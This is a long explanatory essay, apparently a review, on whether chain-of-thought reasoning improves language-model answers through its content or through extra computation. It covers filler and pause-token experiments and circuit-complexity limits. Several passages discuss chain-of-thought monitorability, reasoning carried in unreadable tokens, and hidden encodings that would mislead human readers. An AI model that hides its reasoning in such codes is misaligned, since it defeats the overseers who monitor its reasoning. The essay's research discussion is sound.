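# Whether reasoning tokens help through their content or through added computation

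## The question, the tests and how a transformer uses extra text

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models usually answer hard questions better when they first write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added eight examples with written-out solutions to the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its score on a set of maths word problems more than doubled. Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers still disagree about why the extra text helps. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares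 it to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in the same essay that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

Wei and colleagues used a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model has to work out how many apples it has now. A model can answer directly; in the paper's illustration, the direct answer is 27, which is wrong. It can also write a row of dots before answering, or write that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 and then answer 9. The dots and the steps both give the model extra computation by putting more tokens before the answer, but only the steps contain information about the apples.

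### How a later position reads earlier text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. Every layer does this at every token's position in the sequence. One part of a layer processes each position separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, and the better its query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's value attention brings in.

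A forward pass is one run of the layers over the text so far. The model converts the top layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples one token according to those probabilities. The software adds the new token to the text and begins the next pass. It stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

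*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model could recompute everything in those stored keys and values from the tokens. The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem written on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board in each interval, so that only what is on the board carries over to the next interval.

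Dots can be more useful than the board analogy suggests. The vector at a dot's position starts out the same for every question, but attention soon brings in information from the question. The vector may then hold the difference between 23 and 20, for example, which a later position can read. Levy and colleagues' point still stands, because the model could recompute that difference from the question and the dots. The order of the text also matters. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler tokens (text that says nothing about the problem, such as dots or counting) raised accuracy when they stood between the question and the answer. They had no effect when they stood before the question, where their positions cannot attend to it.

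### Width and serial depth

When 100 dots separate the question from the answer, a model with 60 layers performs 100 × 60 = 6,000 extra layer-by-position computations. The dots add width, which is work the model does in parallel. Serial depth, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, stays at 60 because information moves up a layer each time it passes to a later position. For example, the output of layer 10 at the first dot can feed layer 11 at the second dot, whose output can feed layer 12 at the third, but the chain must end at layer 60.

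It makes no difference to this count whether the experimenter inserts the dots or the model writes them. When the model writes them, each pass through the 60 layers ends in the choice of a token, but if that choice is always a dot, the first layer at the next position receives a dot and nothing else. The result from the top of the stack has no way back to the bottom. (A model free to choose how many dots to write could pass a little information through the count, which is a good reason for an experimenter to fix the number.)

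An informative token does let later layers pass a result back to earlier ones. If the model writes "3" after its subtraction, the first layer at the next position starts from that 3, and the model has another 60 layers to work out what follows from it. One hundred informative tokens therefore allow up to about 6,000 steps in sequence, with the same amount of computation as the dots. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that written tokens are the only route from a transformer's later layers to its earlier ones, so any sufficiently long serial computation has to pass through them. The 6,000 steps are an upper limit, since much of an ordinary chain of thought consists of words like "so" and "the", and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the vector it was computed from could hold.

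Width helps with problems that split into many parts that can be solved independently. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built such a task in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. One dot can compute the sum of one pair, the next layer can check whether a third string brings that sum to zero, and the answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. But if a problem takes several hundred steps, each of which needs the result of the previous one, and there is no shortcut, a 60-layer model can't solve it with any number of dots. Theorists state this limit exactly in terms of complexity classes.

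Counting in layers is only a convenience, because "layer" has no strict definition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts the longest path through a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. By this measure, summing n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Attention sums over all positions, so extra tokens lengthen the path, but only slightly. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps for T tokens of text. Going from 100 tokens to 200 raises the bound by 20 steps, from roughly 11,455 to 11,475.

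The argument also depends on the model's design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth in this stricter sense closely tracks layer count across open-weight models, with some exceptions. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within one pass, so the 60 in the example would have to be layers times loops. Designs that pass internal state directly from one position to the next weaken the argument more. Recurrent layers do this, and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that includes them, has markedly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. Latent-reasoning models go further and feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer in place of a token. In these designs a blank position can carry a result onward, so dots may increase serial depth.

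### Content, computation and cueing

A chain of thought may improve a model's answers through what the text states, the extra computation its tokens allow, or cueing, in which the text changes the kind of answer the model gives.

The text's content matters if changing its meaning, while keeping the number of tokens the same, changes the answer. Suppose someone alters the cafeteria solution to read 23 − 20 = 8. The model will answer 14 if it relies on this text and 9 if it does not. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a looser version of this test. Their model continued the reasoning after an inserted mistake, so the length could vary too. In their example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model concluded 6% instead of 7.2% and picked a wrong option.

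A fair objection to the definition is that it doesn't settle whose reading of the meaning counts. Levy and colleagues describe a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its answers are correct, but its text would mislead any human reader. Paraphrasing is a partial check for hidden codes, because it keeps the meaning but breaks any code based on word choice. When Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so a code based on word choice did not drive the gain, at least in their 175-billion-parameter model.

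Content and computation are not fully separate explanations, however. Any extra token adds width, but only tokens that carry a result add serial depth, so the added depth depends on content. When accuracy falls after dots replace written steps, the drop shows that width alone was not enough, not that computation was irrelevant. This applies to the first such experiment, in which Wei and colleagues had models write as many dots as the needed equation had characters and found accuracy about the same as with direct answers.

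Cueing is the hardest of the candidate explanations to isolate. Lanham and colleagues mention in a footnote that reasoning text might help by prompting the model to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful writer, whether or not the model reaches its answer through that reasoning. Kambhampati's mumbling is also a form of cueing, in which the text fills the context with material that makes a good answer easier to retrieve. Wei and colleagues tried examples in which the reasoning came after the answer, and again found no gain over direct answers. This is evidence against the idea that worked examples in the prompt are enough to cue the model. It is little evidence about cues in the model's own reasoning, which here comes too late to affect the answer.

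A cue can also reduce accuracy. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on four-digit multiplication. The model got 90.6% of the problems right when it answered directly after ten solved examples. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the model switched from short answers to long outputs. It could still multiply, but the filler had changed the kind of text it produced.

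### How much of the gain a substitute recovers

Raw accuracies from different models and tasks are hard to compare. The recovered share puts them on one scale, as the part of the gain from a full chain of thought that a substitute text still gives:

recovered share = (accuracy with substitute text − accuracy of direct answer) / (accuracy with full chain of thought − accuracy of direct answer)

A share of 0 means the substitute does no better than a direct answer, and a share of 1 means it does as well as the full reasoning. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer on a puzzle about matching pairs of inputs. It scored 78.7% with direct answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps, so filler recovered 14.9 of the 16.4 points gained with written steps, a share of 0.91. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5, a large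 commercial model from Anthropic, on 907 fairly easy competition math problems. The model scored 45.2% with direct answers, 51.0% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 90.6% with reasoning, so the share was 0.13.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.13 is large, but the two tests differ in several ways. Pfau and colleagues chose a task that suits parallel work and trained their model on filler, while Opus 4.5 was tested on ordinary problems with no reported training on filler. Greenblatt's comparison also allowed up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning but only a few hundred of filler, so the lower figure reflects both the lack of content and the shorter text.

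The ratio is unreliable where reasoning barely helps. In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, a chain of thought added about 15 points on a set of algebra problems but only 1 point on a logic test, and it lowered the score on a text-completion task by nearly 5 points. Dividing by a 1-point gain magnifies noise, and dividing by a loss gives an uninterpretable result. Even a reliable ratio of 1 shows only that the substitute is sufficient, since a model may solve a problem in parallel when it has only dots and step by step when it can write.

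### The tests and their confounds

Each test below damages or replaces some text and is meant to keep everything else the same. Few-shot demonstrations are solved examples in the prompt, and a reasoning trace is the chain of thought for one problem.

| Test | What it holds fixed | What it varies | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler: dots or counting in place of reasoning | Question and model; ideally also the number of tokens | Whether the text says anything about the problem | Filler shifts positions and attention, and may change the answer format |
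| Repetition: the question several times over | The information available | Number of positions, and chances to reread the question | A second copy is not blank; its positions see the whole question |
| Scrambling: the words or steps of a finished chain in a new order | The tokens and their number | Order, and with it the argument | Key numbers, and often the answer itself, survive |
| Masking: no attention from later positions to chosen steps | The text on the page and its length | Which steps can inform the answer | Unmasked positions may already have absorbed the masked steps |
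| Invalid examples: demonstrations with wrong steps | Format, topic and rough length of the demonstrations | Validity of the steps on show | The model may still write correct steps of its own |
| Corrupted training data: wrong or mismatched traces | Training questions and final answers | Trace validity, or the fit between trace and problem | The model may learn to reach answers without using the trace |

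The confound in the filler row matters in practice. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the computation at those positions could not use the question. Another model, Qwen3-235B, still gained from the filler on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. They suggest that the filler may have helped by redistributing attention or shifting positions. A gain from filler is therefore evidence of added computation only if a further check shows that the computation at the filler positions concerns the problem.

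Repeating the question raises a different difficulty, because a gain could reflect better reading of the question as much as extra computation. Positions early in the first copy cannot attend to the end of the question, but every position in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Greenblatt got 51.2% from Opus 4.5 with five copies of each problem, almost exactly what counting to 300 gave, but similar scores do not establish a common cause.

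Scrambling, masking and invalid examples are all applied to a model after training, whereas corrupted training data changes the model itself. Training on thousands of traces unrelated to their problems favors other ways of reaching the answer. A model's success after such training shows that valid traces are unnecessary for learning the task, but not that a model trained on valid traces ignores their content.

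## What extra positions add in theory, and what only written steps add

Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how well they split into parallel work, defines the difference between width and serial depth exactly. A circuit here is a network of gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of rounds it needs if gates work in parallel.

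### Problems that take a fixed number of rounds

AC0 is the family of problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input gets. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially (like n² or n⁵, not 2ⁿ). Adding majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, allows a circuit to count and gives the larger family TC0.

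The standard example is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Theorists proved in the 1980s that no AC0 circuit can compute it. A circuit whose gates can count needs only two rounds. In the first round, gate k outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones, so a string with three ones turns on gates 1, 2 and 3. The second round adds these outputs with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the result is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. TC0 circuits can also multiply and divide n-bit numbers.

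A transformer that answers directly stays within TC0 because its number of layers is fixed. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then connects the layers. Each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth, so 60 layers make a circuit 60 times as deep as one layer's, whether the question has 100 tokens or a million. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over positions, and averaging n numbers requires counting.

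The upper bound also depends on precision, the number of bits the model uses for each number. Theorists usually let precision grow with the logarithm of n, which is just enough to index the positions and average over them. If precision stays constant, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, and the upper bound drops from TC0 to AC0. Both assumptions idealize real models, which mostly compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers.

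### What dots can add

Adding a polynomial number of dots doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. The extra positions make the equivalent circuit larger but no deeper, and TC0 already allows any polynomial size. Dots may still help with problems inside TC0. Without them, attention on n tokens compares about n² pairs of positions per layer, so a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the model. The model therefore can't solve a problem that needs more gates than that, even if a larger circuit could solve it in a few layers.

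London and Kanade (2025) formalized and proved this idea in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. In their construction, each blank token represents one gate or wire of a circuit, and its positional encoding (the vector that marks a token's place in the sequence) records what that gate or wire connects to. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer: the first copies gate outputs onto the wires, and the second combines the wires at the next gate. With polynomially many blank tokens, a constant-precision transformer can compute everything in AC0, and one with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0.

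London and Kanade prove that, at constant precision, a model without blank tokens cannot reach the whole class, so the blanks add power. Their cleanest result assumes that the model's vectors grow with log n and that each input length may have its own separately designed weights. If one simple procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, the proof covers only models of a given depth and requires a number of blanks that grows faster than any polynomial. At logarithmic precision they have no proof of a strict gain, because theorists know too little about how large TC0 circuits have to be. They also prove that adding blanks does not make up for depth, even within AC0. For any number of layers, some deeper model computes more than the shallower one can with any polynomial number of blanks.

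*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with polynomial padding can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. It uses the fact that each problem in TC0 corresponds to a logical formula with k variables, which range over positions in the input, and phrases such as "for some position" or "for most pairs of positions". The transformer sets aside one blank for each way of assigning positions to the variables, nᵏ in all for an input of length n, and evaluates the formula level by level at every blank in parallel. For Pfau and colleagues' task of finding three strings that sum to zero, a formula with one variable per string would need a blank for every triple, or a million blanks for 100 strings, while the method with one dot per pair needs about 5,000. The construction uses the same weights for every input length, but it idealizes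 attention as a plain average over the best-matching positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that if a padded model repeats a block of layers about log n times, it can solve problems that theorists believe lie outside TC0, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network. Looping gives the model more serial depth without requiring it to write anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a stronger result, that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

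These theorems rest on different idealizations, but Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that most of these choices hardly matter for models with polynomial padding. Softmax attention, which real models use, gives the same classes as idealized averaging attention. Short and long vectors also give the same classes, provided that each position holds at least about log n bits in total. Precision determines whether the class is AC0 or TC0, and depth determines how far beyond these classes a looped model gets. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved in general, that transformers of modest size fall short of the full classes without padding. Their proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, so the results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers in real models.

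### Parity in a small trained model

London and Kanade also trained transformers on parity. The models had 2 layers, 4 attention heads and vectors of length 32, and trained on 500,000 random strings at each of several lengths from 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the correct final answer, no model beat chance at any length, with or without pause tokens (blank tokens that a model trains with). So London and Kanade added intermediate targets. One model had as many pause tokens as the string had bits, and at the kth pause token it had to predict whether the string contained at least k ones, which is the first round of the two-round circuit. The model without pause tokens had to predict the parity of the bits so far instead, because only its last position can attend to the whole string.

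Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. A third model also had no pause tokens, but every position could attend to the whole string, including later bits. It stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did even better. Pause tokens may therefore help here largely by adding positions that can attend to the whole input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that an ordinary transformer can imitate one with unrestricted attention if it gets one blank token per input token for each of its layers.

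The model with pause tokens and the ordinary model without them also had different intermediate targets, so the gap between them may not come from the tokens alone. The model with pause tokens had the same targets as the one with unrestricted attention, so the smaller gap between those two is better evidence that separate workspace helps.

### What written tokens can add

Written tokens can let a transformer compute for more than a fixed number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove this by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step and which way the head moved, so t tokens cover t steps. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the recorded moves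 to get the head's location, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step.

With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer could run the transformer in polynomial time. The proof that it can solve every problem in P assumes idealized attention and a slightly generalized form of normalization, but the proof that it can't solve problems outside P doesn't need either assumption.

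*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can simulate a circuit by writing the value of one gate per token. For each gate, attention fetches the values of the two inputs, and the model computes the output and writes it as the next token. The first layer can then use that value when the model computes later gates. T tokens can therefore simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep.

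Very short chains add almost nothing. If a model writes log₂ n tokens that are each 0 or 1, only n different chains are possible. A parallel circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain of about log n tokens leaves a constant-precision model inside AC0.

The table sets the results side by side, for models whose vectors grow with log n.

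| Between question and answer | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Part of AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Polynomially many dots | Exactly AC0 | Exactly TC0 |
| About log n written tokens | Within AC0 | Within TC0 |
| About n written tokens | Any process with a fixed, finite set of states | The same |
| Polynomially many written tokens | All of P | Exactly P |

### Following five cups

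Suppose a model must track five cups in a row, A to E, while someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. If the model writes down the row after each swap, it produces BACDE, BECDA, BEADC and AEBDC, which shows that cup A is back in first place. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the work per swap is small and constant. A model with a few layers can therefore follow a thousand swaps as well as four, if it makes no mistakes.

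Without written steps, the model has to combine the swaps inside its layers. It can do this in rounds, first combining pairs of neighboring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. A thousand swaps take about 10 rounds, and a million take about 20. Dots don't reduce the number of rounds, and they aren't needed for space because the positions of the swaps themselves can hold the combined rearrangements. Once the list needs more rounds than the layers can perform, this method fails with any number of dots.

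Tracking five or more cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the family that circuits of two-input gates can solve in about log n rounds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this is because any other problem in the family can be converted into this one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) points out that following chess moves and evaluating code contain the same problem. If dots were enough to track the cups at every length, a fixed number of rounds would be enough too, and TC0 would equal NC1, which theorists widely doubt.

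Li and colleagues trained small transformers on almost exactly this task, composing a list of rearrangements of five items. The models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing one of five. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements at the input positions, without feeding the predictions back in. These models had the same information in training but no written state to work from, and they did far worse than models that wrote the arrangements down. The extra training signal therefore does not account for the gain. The experiment did not test dots, so its evidence against them is indirect.

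Tracking the cups is a mild case because it has a shortcut, combining swaps in pairs. Li and colleagues also tested repeated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime. No comparable shortcut is known for large primes. Even a one-layer transformer could do this task with written steps. However, the primes in the experiment were below 1,000, which is too small for the usual hardness assumption to apply.

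### Which limits are proved

At constant precision, written steps provably let a model compute more than dots do. With polynomially many dots, a model can solve exactly the problems in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, but a model with enough written steps can compute it. Tracking five cups is also outside AC0, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

At logarithmic precision, the same comparison depends on open questions. Written steps do more than dots only if TC0 is smaller than P, and dots are unable to solve the cups problem only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is a stronger assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open for decades. That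 result doesn't settle anything about TC0, but it makes a long history of failed attempts a weaker reason to expect the question of whether TC0 equals P to stay open.

### From what a model could compute to what it does compute

All of these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. For example, a two-round circuit solves parity, yet London and Kanade's models learned nothing from the answers alone. Their general construction is also unlike anything in a trained language model, because it stores the wiring of one particular circuit in the positional encodings. A construction that needs n³ blanks requires a million for a 100-token question, while Greenblatt's test of Opus 4.5 used a few hundred filler tokens. The theorems are therefore compatible with small gains or none from dots in a deployed model, and with large gains on a task that suits parallel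 work, such as Pfau and colleagues'.

The limits are also easy to overstate, because they concern the worst case as questions grow without bound. Li and colleagues write that their theory explains why dots did no better than direct answers in Wei and colleagues' experiment. That explanation is possible, but it does not follow from the theorem. The cafeteria problem takes two steps of arithmetic, which is well within the depth of a large model, so the dots probably did not fail because of a shortage of rounds. More likely, the model had not learned to do the steps without writing them out, or to use the extra positions at all.

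The theory also doesn't show that a model that writes its steps is using them. A chain of thought can carry intermediate results, but on an easy problem the layers may already have the answer before the model writes the first word. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the written tokens have to carry these results only when a computation is too long for the layers. Even then, the tokens need not be readable. The chain in Li and colleagues' proof is a string of 0s and 1s, one per gate, which a person couldn't interpret without the circuit diagram.

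The content of the chain of thought matters in Li and colleagues' construction, because a single wrong bit can corrupt every gate that depends on it. Yet their introduction gives evidence that the form of a chain of thought may matter more than its content, such as the finding that examples with wrong steps still help.

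## Training models to compute over blank or invented tokens

Dots can in theory give a model more parallel computation, but the model still has to learn to use it. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this by choosing a task that splits into independent parts and showing the model those parts during training. Their experiment is the clearest case of contentless text replacing written reasoning, and its failed versions are almost as informative as the successful one.

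### One dot for each pair

In their 3SUM task, the model looks for three strings of digits that sum to zero modulo 10 in every position. One of their examples is A05 B75 C22 D13, where the letters are labels. Adding B, C and D gives 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first position and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second. Both sums end in 0, so the answer is True.

Checking every triple takes 4 sums here, but 220 for a list of twelve, which has only 66 pairs. With four strings there are six pairs, and each can have its own dot:

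| Dot | Pair | Sum | String needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| 2 | A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| 3 | A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| 4 | B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

At each dot, the model computes that dot's sum in one layer and searches for the missing string in the next. No dot's computation depends on another dot's result, so all six can run at the same time.

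The written chain of thought for this problem lists the same pairs: AB 70, AC 27, AD 18, BC 97, BD 88, and finally "CD B", which names the string that completes the last pair. Dots can replace this chain of thought because, unusually, each entry depends only on the question and never on an earlier entry.

The model had 34 million parameters and four layers, and it started from random weights. Half of its 10 million training examples contained the written sums, and the other half had dots in their place. On lists of twelve three-digit strings, it scored 100% with either dots or written sums, so the recovered share was 1. A model trained only on direct answers scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random, even though it went through the data 25 times instead of 5. The direct-answer model could solve the task on lists of six strings, so its failure on twelve was due to the length of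 the lists.

The dots might have helped for some other reason, such as the change in positions, so Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held useful information. They froze all but the last attention layer of a model trained on lists of 14 strings with 184 dots, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. This fits the pairwise method, since 14 strings make 91 pairs, about half of 184.

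A retrained layer could in principle compute the answer by itself, so they ran the same test on a model given lists easy enough to solve without dots. That model needed only 2% of the dots to reach 100% accuracy. The frozen layers in the harder case had therefore put relevant information at the dots, although the test doesn't show whether each dot held exactly one sum.

Their other task, 2SUM, is to count the pairs of strings that sum to zero. A transformer can normally do this without extra tokens, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the strings by shifting every digit and put the key to the shifts at the end of the question. The original strings come before the key, so the model cannot use the key at their positions. This is the pair-matching puzzle on which filler recovered about 0.9 of the gain from written steps, based on the best of five runs for each kind of text. The filler repeated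 the disguised strings with dots between them. Because each copy came after the key, the model could undo the disguise at that copy's position. The 2SUM result therefore partly reflects rereading the question, and 3SUM is cleaner evidence that models can compute over blank tokens.

### What the model could not learn from

Pfau and colleagues also tried training without the written sums. Models that saw only dots and final answers stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14 in all three runs, no better than models that answered directly. The only feedback was whether the final True or False was correct, which gives very little guidance about what each dot should compute. London and Kanade's parity models failed, apparently for the same reason, until they had intermediate targets.

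More ordinary written reasoning didn't help either. In these serial chains, the model looks for triples whose first digits sum to zero modulo 10, and checks the other digits only for those. Take the strings 15, 75, 22 and 13. The first three pass the first check, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, but fail the second, because 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. The chain then moves on to 75, 22 and 13, which pass both. Whether the model makes the second check depends on the result of the first, so a row of dots can't simply copy the procedure.

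After training on a mix of serial chains and dots, eight of nine models did no better with dots than with direct answers. The ninth scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them. Most reasoning that people write down is also serial, so a model that learns from ordinary text would have to find a parallel method itself before dots could help much.

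### Pause tokens from pretraining onward

A year earlier, in *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had tried blank tokens on ordinary language tasks. They added the tokens during both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict general text, and finetuning, the shorter training on a particular task. They trained their larger model, which had about 1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text.

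In pretraining, Goyal and colleagues inserted a special pause token at random places in the text, with the number of pauses equal to 10% of the sequence length. Training normally penalizes the model for every next token it predicts badly, but they skipped the penalty wherever the next token was a pause. In "had 23 [pause] apples", for example, the model isn't trained to predict the pause after "23". It is trained to predict "apples" from the pause's position, so it learns to do useful computation there. In finetuning and testing, they added 10 or 50 pauses after the question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

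They compared pretraining and finetuning, each with and without pauses, in all four combinations. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's scores, averaged over five finetuning runs. Where finetuning included pauses, the score is the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses.

| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
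| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| GSM8k (school maths problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
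| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The model improved on eight of the nine tasks when it had pauses in both pretraining and finetuning. Using pauses only in finetuning produced smaller gains and lowered the scores on GSM8k and Web Questions. Pretraining with pauses and then leaving them out helped little on most tasks, so most of the benefit came from having the pauses at test time, not from better general training. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model toward answering quickly. The standard model did not improve when given periods instead of pauses.

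The gains across tasks differ from what one would expect if pauses worked like a chain of thought. The largest gain was on SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, where more positions may let the model spread its attention more finely over the passage. On GSM8k, the one task that needs multi-step arithmetic, the gain was one point, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9 across runs. The SQuAD gain disappeared in a smaller model with 130 million parameters.

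Pause tokens placed before the question also raised the SQuAD score, to 44.0. Goyal and colleagues let every position in the prompt attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so these pause tokens could attend to the question. This could explain the apparent conflict with Brauer and colleagues' finding that filler before the question has no effect.

### What followed from pause tokens

Later researchers mostly skipped pretraining with pauses, which is expensive, and mostly got disappointing results, as Goyal and colleagues' comparison would predict. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model, with pauses between question and answer. It scored 16.4% on GSM8k, against 16.5% without pauses. Other researchers have since looked for better places to put the pauses, such as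 before words that are hard for the model to predict. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes this approach among its predecessors.

Blank tokens may also make learning faster without raising the final score. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), researchers trained models to find paths through a graph that the models had memorized. Adding blank tokens after the prompt raised accuracy for the same amount of training, and adding more of them sped up learning further.

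In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-1.7B on written solutions and compared several places to insert the same number of pauses, without training the model to predict them. Pauses between question and solution lowered the average maths score slightly, from 51.4 to 50.5, and raised the code score from 65.2 to 66.6. Pauses at the ends of reasoning steps or lines of code raised the maths score to 53.9 and the code score to 67.7. Both gains disappeared when the model was also trained to predict those pauses.

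The maths gain looks fragile, because 2.0 of its 2.5 points come from four extra correct answers on a 40-problem test. However, Kim and colleagues found gains in all six models they tested on maths, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

They suggest that the pauses help preserve the model's existing knowledge. In ordinary finetuning, the model has to predict the first word of each step from the end of the previous one, which pulls it toward the style of the new data. A pause between steps reduces this pull. In a small experiment, they trained a model on one rule for generating numbers and then on another. The model learned the second rule equally well with or without pauses, but its error on the first rose to only about 1.5 with them, compared with 6 without.

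They also tried reinforcement learning in which the model wrote its solutions without pauses, and the software inserted pauses only when computing the weight updates. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for a larger one. These gains are small, but the model solved the problems without pauses, so extra computation at pauses can't have produced the solutions. A gain from pause training therefore doesn't show by itself that a model computes anything at the pauses when it answers.

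### Invented tokens that carry information

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained a model to use tokens that are unreadable but not blank. They added 64 new tokens to its vocabulary, with arbitrary letter names and no initial meaning. Before answering, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens, in an order it chooses for each problem.

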